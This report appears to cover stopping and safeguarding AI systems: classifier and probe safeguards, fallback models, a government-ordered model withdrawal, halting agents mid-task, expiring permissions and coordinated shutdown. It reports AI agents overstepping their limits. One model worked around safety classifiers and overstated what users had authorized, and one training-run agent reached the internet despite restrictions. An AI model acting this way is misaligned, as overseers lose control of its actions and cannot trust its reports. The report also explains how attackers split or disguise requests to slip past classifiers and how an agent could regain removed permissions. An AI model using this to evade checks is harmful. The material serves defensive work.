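A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests without removing the dangerous knowledge from the weights. A classifier checks each request and answer for forbidden material, such as help with a biological weapon. When it finds some, the program that runs the model can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model. All other requests go through as usual, so this is a partial shutdown that works one request at a time. The company can widen the block, narrow it or lift it for approved users without retraining the model.

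### How a classifier stops an answer

A classifier scores each request, and the program blocks the request if the score exceeds a threshold. Older systems used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and each checked its text without the other. Attackers exploited this by scattering a forbidden question through harmless-looking text, or by having the model answer in code words that meant little without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a single classifier that reads both together. It checks the request, then rechecks the exchange as the model writes its answer, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high.

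A probe needs much less computation than a separate classifier. It is a small program that reads the activations the model produces anyway. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

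In the final version of their system, built at Anthropic, the probe checks every exchange, and a separate classifier also checks those that the probe scores as suspicious. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage only sends the exchange to the classifier. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal.

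The table compares this system with three predecessors. A serious bypass is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious bypasses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
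| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The newest system adds much less computation than the oldest. An earlier version of these classifiers added 23 per cent to the computation needed to run the model, so if the oldest system in the table added about the same, the newest adds less than 1 per cent. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last figure is based on one successful attempt in about 198,000. If attempts were independent, a system no better than the oldest would have had about a 12 per cent chance of letting through one or none.

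Computer security requests are harder to classify, because a defender's questions look much like an attacker's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for different kinds of request. The next table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a classifier, and for the probe the researchers selected.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
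|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Plain short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks buried in very long text | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks built up over several messages | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% |

A classifier can do well on one kind of request and fail on another. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks buried in long text, because a few harmful tokens hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands. The probe in the table averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. Kramár and colleagues also tested using the probe alone for clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash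 alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the comparison had wide uncertainty.

Disguised requests can also change how models rank on safety. *False Floors* (2026) examined systems that choose between models based on a request's predicted risk. When requests were written in one evasive style, the model that had seemed safest produced harmful output in 82 per cent of the cases it failed to flag.

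### A million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest:

- dangerous requests caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- dangerous requests missed: 5
- harmless requests flagged: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Attacks are as rare here as harmful actions were for the hospital's monitor, so only about 1 flagged request in 54 is dangerous. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

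How much harm those 5,000 false alarms do depends on the fallback. If a refusal harms a user by 1 unit and a somewhat weaker answer by 0.1, sending the requests to a fallback model instead of refusing them reduces the total harm from 5,000 units to 500. The company can then tolerate the extra false alarms from a more sensitive classifier. The 95 dangerous requests also go to the fallback, so it must be too weak to help with them or have its own safeguards, but ideally it is nearly as capable as the main model at everything else.

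Some users also get far more false alarms than the average. Suppose 10,000 of 1 million harmless requests concern security, and the classifier has the false-alarm rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the table. It flags about 1,400 of the security requests and about 3,000 of the rest, so people asking about security receive about a third of the false alarms while making 1 per cent of the requests. A fallback that is weak at security is also least useful to them.

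An attacker who is blocked can try again. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, 14 independent attempts give a better than even chance that at least one will. Real attempts are not independent, and each blocked one gives the company a reason to look at the account. To catch the attacker, the company therefore has to keep records of requests and connect them over time.

### When the classifier itself is down

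A classifier can crash or become overloaded while the main model is working normally. The system must then either serve requests unchecked (failing open) or stop serving them (failing closed). Davidovich, Amar and colleagues chose to fail closed when they tested coding agents under security restrictions in *Permission Denied* (2026). Each run started only after a program confirmed that every restriction was active.

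For a public service, the harm done by failing closed depends on the fallback. If the million requests arrive evenly over a day, about 42,000 arrive in an hour, and about four of them are dangerous. Refusing every request for that hour does 42,000 units of harm, while sending them all to the weaker model does about 4,200. Refusal is better than serving unchecked only if a dangerous answer does at least 10,000 times as much harm as a refused request. With the weaker model as a fallback, that threshold falls to about 1,000 times. Help with a biological weapon clearly passes both thresholds and an insulting joke passes neither, so a company could sensibly fail closed on one subject and open on another.

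Failing open is riskier than these figures suggest, because attackers may notice an outage or cause one by flooding the classifier with requests. But sending all requests to the fallback instead would require enough spare capacity to handle them. A fallback that normally handles 0.5 per cent of requests would suddenly receive 200 times as many and could be overwhelmed, like the remote staff who couldn't answer hundreds of robotaxis at once.

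A two-stage system can limit the disruption if its second stage fails. In Anthropic's design, a probe passes 5.5 per cent of traffic on to a separate classifier. If the classifier fails but the probe still works, only that 5.5 per cent needs to go to the fallback.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic used a fallback model on a large scale when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. In April the company had judged a predecessor too dangerous for general use and limited it to selected organizations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that a public version followed in less than three months.

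The public version was Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about computer security, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a competing model on its answers. These requests were diverted to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user was notified. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

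The fallback model, Opus 4.8, was unusually good. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering the diverted requests, scored four points above the next-best model, Opus 4.8 alone, on a general index of AI ability. So a user whose question about blood tests was diverted still got an answer from one of the strongest models available, although the index doesn't measure how much worse the answer was on that subject.

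Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. This margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss an attack. It also means that a jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards, may unlock only the probably harmless material within the margin.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers diverted requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The share can be higher for people who work in long sessions. At the 0.5 per cent false-alarm rate used above, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5 per cent in a session of 10 requests and 39 per cent in a session of 100.

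Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and found none. But Anthropic disclosed at the launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief early test.

### The withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received the government order that led it to withdraw both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Perez notes that the order has not been published and its legal basis has not been stated, so most of what is known about the reasons for it comes from Anthropic.

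According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company later learned that the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Mondaq describes the wider fear as hackers using Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's systems. A government that has just seen the safeguards fail can't immediately know how much more the same technique might unlock, which is a reason to stop the model first and investigate afterwards.

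Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the finding did not justify withdrawing the model. It described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and argued that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that, because no safeguard in the industry stops every jailbreak, applying the same standard to all companies would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

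Anthropic's later tests supported the technical part of this objection. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also says that government testers agreed its old and new safeguards were extremely strong. On this evidence, the withdrawal was probably unnecessary. But nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and a technique that revealed nothing new in the cases tested might still do so in others.

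### What users lost

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, but other partners waited longer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's other models remained in service throughout, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* also reported. Fable's users could therefore continue with Opus 4.8, which had already been answering their diverted requests. Anthropic's posts do not report how many did so or how many went to a competitor. Most of them probably lost little, because they had had the new model for only three days and few could have come to depend on it. Mythos users lost more, because they had been chosen for work that needed its security skills, which a general-purpose fallback could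 not replace.

The same order a year later could be far more disruptive. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy practice whose AI agent takes on new clients, checks that they comply with the rules and sends out contracts. The practice might tolerate an interruption of a few days but not several months. It would have little recourse against its supplier, because Anthropic's standard terms allow the suspension of a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the consequences. Mondaq advises businesses to use older models where they are good enough, since an authority is less likely to order those shut down. It also advises them to test switching to another supplier or to manual work.

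### Why a partial shutdown became a full one

A stricter classifier couldn't have satisfied the order. Anthropic had built Fable 5 to separate requests by subject, but the order barred foreign nationals from using the model even for harmless requests. Anthropic had no nationality check and no time to build one, because the order took effect immediately. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Even the small group of organizations using Mythos 5 would have had to establish each employee's nationality.

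Better records might have kept the models available to some people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. These controls would require collecting identity documents from a very large number of people, and they might not help if the next order divided users by employer or location instead. Organizations are easier to check than individuals, and approved US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 once the government agreed to a selective return.

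The Amazon report also gave a reason to distrust the classifier, which separated safe requests from dangerous ones. If the classifier is in doubt, the operator needs a cruder way to block dangerous requests that doesn't rely on it, such as turning off the whole model.

This was a full shutdown for Fable 5, but Anthropic's service as a whole lost only its best model. Opus 4.8 had answered the diverted requests before the order, and afterwards it was available for all requests. An older model that is already running and handling some of the traffic is a much better fallback than one the company has to bring back into service in an emergency.

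### Moving the boundary

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. At least at first, it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic later narrowed the block on biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests diverted, because improving the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what to block, asked internal and outside experts to comment on the changes, and retrained the classifier on examples based on the new rules. The update of 7 August reduced biology diversions by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results and help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology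 and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so a vaccine researcher might not notice the improvement.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60 per cent fewer false alarms in computer security, partly because the company now lets anyone use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Because this policy change accounts for part of the reduction, the figure overstates how much better the classifier became at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. The new policy also openly permits most of what the Amazon researchers obtained by getting round the safeguards in June.

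These classifiers are designed mainly to stop dangerous users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models reports that, during internal use, Mythos 5.1 itself sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task. It sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorized. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but an agent that produces a million outputs a day could still cause dozens of them daily.

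## Can an AI agent be stopped without leaving its work half done?

Blocking a question with a classifier leaves nothing to clean up, because the model hasn't done anything yet. An agent, however, may be halfway through a task that involves other people. Suppose the hospital's agent is buying 200 vials of an antibiotic. It reserves the vials on the supplier's website until six o'clock and pays £4,000. Its last step is to email the supplier the delivery address and payment reference, but the staff halt it just before it does.

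The agent stops, but the supplier has £4,000 it can't match to an order, and at six o'clock it puts the vials back on sale. The hospital's accounts show that the antibiotic has been paid for, so nobody looks for another source until the hospital runs out.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent:

| Place | What stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
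|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Use of the tools cut off | The program, which may retry or use another tool | The organisation using the agent |
| The server running the program | That copy of the program | The model, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere | The organisation using the agent, or its cloud operator |
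| The servers running the model | Answers to the program's requests | The program and the tool calls it has already made | Model provider |
| The processors | Computing on those chips | Work on other chips | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Equipment on that supply | Equipment elsewhere | Utility or data centre |

None of these halts reverses what the agent has already done. If the model has just issued an instruction to pay, stopping the model won't stop the payment, because the program carries out the instruction. Closing the program's connection to the bank will stop the payment if the bank hasn't yet received the instruction.

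The hospital controls the tool interfaces, and often the program's server, so it can act there without asking anyone. It can also close the bank connection while keeping the connection to the ventilation controls open. Intervening at the places further down the table is much less selective. Shutting down the model's servers could cut off the provider's other customers while leaving the hospital's program running. Perez notes that current export controls on processors govern who can acquire the chips, but not what the chips do afterwards.

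Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that staff need to find the unfinished purchase, and it may not stop the agent. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that engineers design services to keep running when someone cuts the power to some of the machines.

Perez adds that the July 2026 incident at OpenAI revealed another place to intervene, the channel agents use to communicate with one another. Closing it wouldn't stop any single agent, but it could stop them from coordinating.

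Stopping an agent at several places may require several firms to cooperate. Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008, is a precedent. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. Their cooperation was voluntary, and one participant, whom Perez quotes, recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

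### Finishing the purchase or undoing it

Database researchers met the problem of half-finished work decades ago. A long job can't lock a database for hours while everyone else waits, so in "Sagas" (1987) Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting it into short steps, T₁ to Tₙ. Each step that might need reversing has a compensating action, C, that counteracts it. If the job stops after step k, the system can run the compensating actions backwards, from Cₖ to C₁. The job then ends in one of two ways:

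- completed: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- reversed: T₁, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₁

The antibiotic purchase has three steps, and the agent stopped after the second. The hospital could reverse the purchase by asking for a refund and then cancelling the reservation, or a pharmacist could complete it by phoning the supplier with the missing details. Completing it makes sense if the staff stopped the agent over leaked emails and the order itself looks right. If they suspect the agent ordered the wrong drug, they should reverse it.

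Either course requires a record that the agent can't alter. The program that makes the payment should note each step before starting it and after finishing it. If the power fails in between, the record shows that a payment began but not whether it went through. Sending it again could pay the supplier twice, so the program should attach a unique reference that lets the bank reject a duplicate.

With such a record, a simple program or a clerk can do the cleanup instead of the agent. In the orderly stop described at the start of this report, the hospital had to trust a suspect agent for a few more minutes while it did this work. But someone must work out the compensating actions beforehand, which is harder when an agent chooses its own steps than when a database job follows a fixed list.

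A compensating action doesn't fully undo the original one. The refund may take days, and the supplier may have turned away another hospital that wanted the vials. Emailing a patient's record has no compensating action, because the recipient has already read it or could at any time. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2 six safeguards*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, recommends building into the workflow both a way to stop the agent and a way to reverse its actions. It also recommends backups on disconnected drives, which would let a company recover files that an agent had deleted.

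Perez suggests delaying the irreversible part of an action. The bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and the mail system could hold a message in a queue. If the hospital held payments for an hour, the staff could cancel the £4,000 payment when they halted the agent. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. An urgent drug order would be an exception.

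Changing the order of the steps can help too. If the agent emailed the supplier before paying, a halt between the two steps would leave an unpaid order. The supplier would probably notice and ask for payment, which would reveal the error without any special equipment.

Engineers also save checkpoints, which are copies of a program's state that it can restart from. These prevent lost work but can cause new errors. A checkpoint saved before the payment has no record of it, so an agent restarted from that checkpoint could pay again. The checkpoint might also contain the malicious message that made the agent misbehave. Before restarting the agent, staff need to compare the checkpoint with the bank's records and remove anything that contributed to the fault.

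### Permissions that run out

All of these halts require somebody to act, but an agent whose permission expires unless someone renews it will stop if nobody does. Perez describes proposals for processors that would need periodic authorisation from their manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. The hospital could make the agent's access to the bank expire in the same way. This fail-safe would work even if a broken connection kept the staff from sending a stop command.

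Choosing how long a permission should last is difficult. Let E be its full length and r the time remaining when the program renews it. At a random moment, the remaining time is equally likely to be anywhere between r and E. If the staff refuse any further renewal at that moment, a bad agent can continue for (E + r)/2 on average and E at most.

A network fault of length D stops a good agent if its permission runs out before the fault ends. The chance of this is zero when D is no longer than r, and certain when D is at least E. In between, it is:

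(D − r) / (E − r)

For a ten-minute fault, this gives:

| Length of permission | When the program renews it | Chance that the fault stops the agent | Average time a bad agent continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | At expiry | 100% | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | At expiry | 17% | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | At expiry | 0.7% | 12 hours |
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes before expiry | 0% | 15 minutes |

Renewing a permission early works better than making it last longer. The 20-minute permission stays valid through every ten-minute fault, and on average it lets a bad agent continue for half as long as the one-hour permission does. However, it requires six times as many renewals.

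But a two-hour fault would stop every agent in the hospital within 20 minutes and could leave dozens of purchases unfinished. The payment system can prevent most of these unfinished purchases by refusing to start any that might outlast the agent's permission. If a purchase takes at most two minutes, the system would accept a new one only when more than two minutes remain. For ventilation, the permission's expiry has to start the fallback fan as well as cut off the agent.

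Expiry is also useless if a program automatically renews every permission, including a bad agent's. Perez makes the same point about processors, where the benefit depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence.

### Coordinated shutdown

Even a careful halt can overlook work that the agent handed to something else. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, sets out a design called coordinated shutdown for tests in which evaluators may deliberately relax some safeguards. The environment keeps a record of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and of the permissions it uses. Agents can't change this record. A shutdown controller then does the following:

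1. It uses the record to find all the related work, including work by other agents.
2. It disables any task that the agent's silence would trigger, and puts a trusted replacement in charge of any service that must continue.
3. It stops the agent, cancels running and pending tasks, and revokes their access.
4. It disables saved instructions, schedules and changed settings that could restart the work.

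An independent verifier then looks for programs still running, tasks still waiting and permissions still in force.

The second step prevents a problem that a plain off switch would cause. Suppose the hospital has a script that resends all unconfirmed orders if the agent has been silent for ten minutes. The script is a sensible precaution against crashes, but halting the agent would also trigger it and might duplicate those orders. The staff therefore have to disable the script before they halt the agent.

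The verifier can be a simple program, because it doesn't need to understand the purchase to find out whether a process is still running. But a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered. In an emergency, Lu would stop the agent first and verify afterwards, since waiting for the check would prolong the danger.

Lu acknowledges that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work. If the hospital can't tell which of 40 overnight jobs belong to the agent, it may have to suspend all 40, including the one that prints the wards' medication lists. Shutdown also can't necessarily undo changes to another organisation's systems or recall information already sent out. These limits will matter more in a hospital than in a test, because a purchasing agent deals with outside organisations all day. Lu reports no trials of the design, so its reliability is unknown.

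The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more emphasis on speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency published interim advice on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the advice as saying that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. The NCSC warns that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, so it recommends controls that also restrict network access and cut the link between the agent and its model. A hospital could do all of this without the model provider's help.

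Stopping an agent immediately can conflict with stopping it in an orderly way, but the hospital can often do both. It can cut the agent's outside connections at once, then work through the record of unfinished tasks while the agent can do little further harm. But cutting the connections will trigger any task on an outside system that is set to start when the agent stops communicating, so the hospital needs to know about such tasks before an emergency.

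Several of the NCSC's other recommendations would make a partial shutdown easier. Giving each agent its own identity lets an organisation cut off one agent without affecting the rest. A proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests, can add the password to them so that the agent never holds a copy. The NCSC also recommends giving credentials the shortest viable lifetime, but "viable" is open to interpretation, so each organisation has to solve the problem of expiry for itself.

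The agency also encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to trace. A victim such as Hugging Face could then ask the operator to stop the agent.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later restored a more restricted way of running code and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. This partial shutdown caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research in the move to secured environments, which suggests that the pause had delayed some of that work too.

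OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine what the model did with its tools. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring increases the monitored models' computing use by an estimated 20 per cent.

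The rule makes a pause the default when the evidence is unclear. This reduces missed shutdowns but makes needless ones more likely when staff are busy. If 20 alerts arrive together and staff can assess only five in half an hour, under the rule they should pause the work that triggered the other 15, even if every alert turns out to be false. That is safer than letting it all continue if the work can stop without harm, which is usually true of a training run but not of a hospital's ventilation.

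An agent that acts every ten seconds could also take 360 actions in the hour before anyone pauses it. The rule is therefore better suited to stopping a long campaign than a single destructive command, which has to be blocked or delayed before it takes effect.

Automatic shutdown would remove much of the wait. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes OpenAI's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The disruption will depend on how often false alarms occur and how much each one stops. Suppose OpenAI's agents take ten million actions a day and the system wrongly classes one in a million as severe. That would cause ten needless shutdowns a day, which is tolerable if each pauses a single agent but not if each pauses them all.

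In September OpenAI chose a much wider stop. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's report that on 20 September an agent in a training run reached the public internet despite restrictions meant to prevent it. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The wording leaves unclear whether training without tools also stopped, but it excludes less capable models and ordinary text answers.

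OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. If other runs depended on the same network restrictions, the failure in one was a reason to doubt the restrictions in all of them, and pausing only the affected run could have left the others running with the same fault.

OpenAI would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses. The pause was still in force when IANS reported on it on 27 September. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised its behaviour. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* calls the pause the company's second in three months. Its headline links the pause to agents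 that had probed government websites, but the report that IANS quotes gives the internet access as the reason.

### Stop commands from strangers

People can easily misuse a stop that is easy to use. The agent that obeyed a stranger at the start of this report comes from *Agents of Chaos* (2026) by Natalie Shapira and colleagues. According to Perez, they found that the display name and the tone of the conversation helped convince the agent, and that it did not check further.

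A safer stop command could only take permissions away. An impostor who used it could still interrupt the service but, unlike that stranger, couldn't get files deleted or gain administrative privileges.

Perez argues that a system should authenticate the command and check that the sender is entitled to order that particular stop. A ward manager might be allowed to stop drug orders for one ward but not the ventilation. These checks, and the means of carrying out the stop, should work independently of the agent so that it cannot decide whether a valid command applies to it. In the hospital, staff would sign in to a separate control panel instead of typing "stop" into a conversation with the agent.

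Strict checks on who can stop an agent increase the risk that a necessary shutdown won't happen. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. Perez would require physical equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to start a safe stop.

How strictly to check the identity of someone ordering a stop depends on the harm the stop could do. Anyone on a ward could be allowed to hold new drug orders for ten minutes, because a prank would do little harm and a pharmacist could release an urgent order. Stopping the ventilation agent should require a confirmed identity unless the fallback fan takes over. Restarting either should also require a confirmed identity, or an impostor could undo a genuine stop.

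### Can the agent get its permissions back?

After a partial shutdown, the agent may be able to use its remaining permissions to regain ones the staff removed. To check for this, the staff can list the remaining permissions and add everything that those permissions could be used to obtain. They then repeat this with the longer list until nothing new appears. If a removed permission is on the final list, the agent has a way to recover it.

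Suppose the hospital has closed the agent's mail account but still lets it edit the pharmacy's overnight script. The script runs under the pharmacy's own account, which can create mail accounts, so the agent could add a line to the script and have a new mail account by morning. None of the permissions on the first list involves email, so someone checking it quickly would probably miss this. The staff can stop the agent from editing the script or take away the pharmacy account's power to create mail accounts. The second option is likely to do less harm, because the agent can then go on maintaining the script.

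The check covers only what is on the list, which can't include a software flaw that nobody has found. The NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. The list must include any keys the agent could have copied and sessions that are already open, since changing a password doesn't always end them. A proxy that holds the passwords is especially useful here because it leaves the agent with nothing to copy.

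Other agents belong on the list too. Even with its own email account closed, the purchasing agent can ask the agent that writes discharge letters to forward a record, as long as the two can exchange messages and the second agent still has email. The hospital must either block messages between them or close both email accounts, which would also stop the discharge letters.

The staff should repeat the check because some routes take time to open. The edited script won't create its mail account until it runs that night, so a verifier that checks only in the first minutes after the shutdown will find nothing wrong.

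## Can essential services carry on without the AI?

After the hospital has stopped its purchasing agent and closed every route by which the agent could regain its permissions, the wards still need drugs. The service can continue without the AI if something else can deliver it in time, which depends mostly on what the hospital arranged before the emergency.

### A test for a fallback

Four questions expose most of the weaknesses in a fallback:

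1. How long can people go without the service?
2. How long does the switch take, including the time staff need to notice the problem and make a decision?
3. How much of the normal load can the fallback carry?
4. Could whatever stopped the AI also stop the fallback?

Here are some invented answers for the hospital:

| Service | Can be absent for | Fallback | Time to switch | Share of load | What could stop both |
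|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation-room ventilation | 6 seconds | Extraction fan at full speed | 5 seconds | 100% | A power cut |
| Drug orders | 1 hour | Pharmacists with telephones | 20 minutes | 60% | A network fault, if the telephones use the same network |
| Summaries of patients' histories | 1 day | Doctors | 1 hour | 30% | Loss of the patients' records |

Without the agent, the pharmacists can handle only 60 per cent of the drug orders. That is enough for a while if no more than 60 per cent are urgent, but the other 40 per cent pile up. After eight hours the backlog is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 hours' worth of orders. If the agent then returns and can work 25 per cent faster than new orders arrive, it needs 3.2/0.25 = 12.8 hours to catch up, so an eight-hour stop causes almost 21 hours of disruption in total.

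A longer stop also makes routine orders urgent. A patient may manage without a repeat prescription for a day but not for a fortnight, so a fallback that works for an afternoon may be inadequate for a month.

### When 45,000 computers crashed

In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers across the United States. No AI had failed, but many hospitals had to use their fallbacks on the same day. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that 45,000 computers went down at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, and that staff switched to paper. They couldn't open patients' records or scheduling tools. According to TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*, the health system cancelled all non-urgent visits that Friday but kept providing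 emergency care.

Staff working on paper could handle only part of the normal load. Cancelling the non-urgent visits reduced the load to a level they could manage, which is an example of graceful degradation. When the computers came back, staff had to bring the electronic records up to date.

The outage also illustrates a shared point of failure. It did not affect Mac or Linux machines. A hospital whose spare computers ran Windows with the same security software could have lost them along with its main ones, but a spare Linux machine or a printed list of patients would still have been usable.

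Neighbouring hospitals can also serve as a fallback by taking in each other's patients, but Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 JAMA study that counted 759 hospitals with network disruptions. That figure measures how widely the fault spread, not how many patients were harmed.

The comparison with AI is limited because the computers at Mass General Brigham mainly stored and displayed information, and the doctors and nurses still knew how to do their jobs without them. If an AI system has been making some of the judgements itself, the people who take over may be out of practice.

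### Do people keep skills that the AI has taken over?

The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using an AI system to spot growths. It compared the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, for examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

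The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examined (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 105). All the endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

It is much less certain that the AI caused the drop. In the second period, doctors also did 734 examinations with the AI switched on, and their detection rate was 25.3 per cent, below the 28.4 per cent from before the AI arrived. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, so the rate with AI should have been around 36 per cent if neither the patients nor the doctors had changed.

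The detection rate may have dropped because the doctors became less attentive in general, or because the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients in the main comparison had been referred. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which would happen if those initial rates had been high partly by chance.

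The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The study therefore found no sign that doctors were missing more of the most dangerous growths, but these growths were too rare for a firm conclusion. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work under both conditions in random order.

If the effect is real, occasional drills are unlikely to preserve doctors' skills. Whether the AI was on depended on the date, so these doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations in the second period without it. That much practice didn't keep their detection rate up, and no hospital would hold drills that often.

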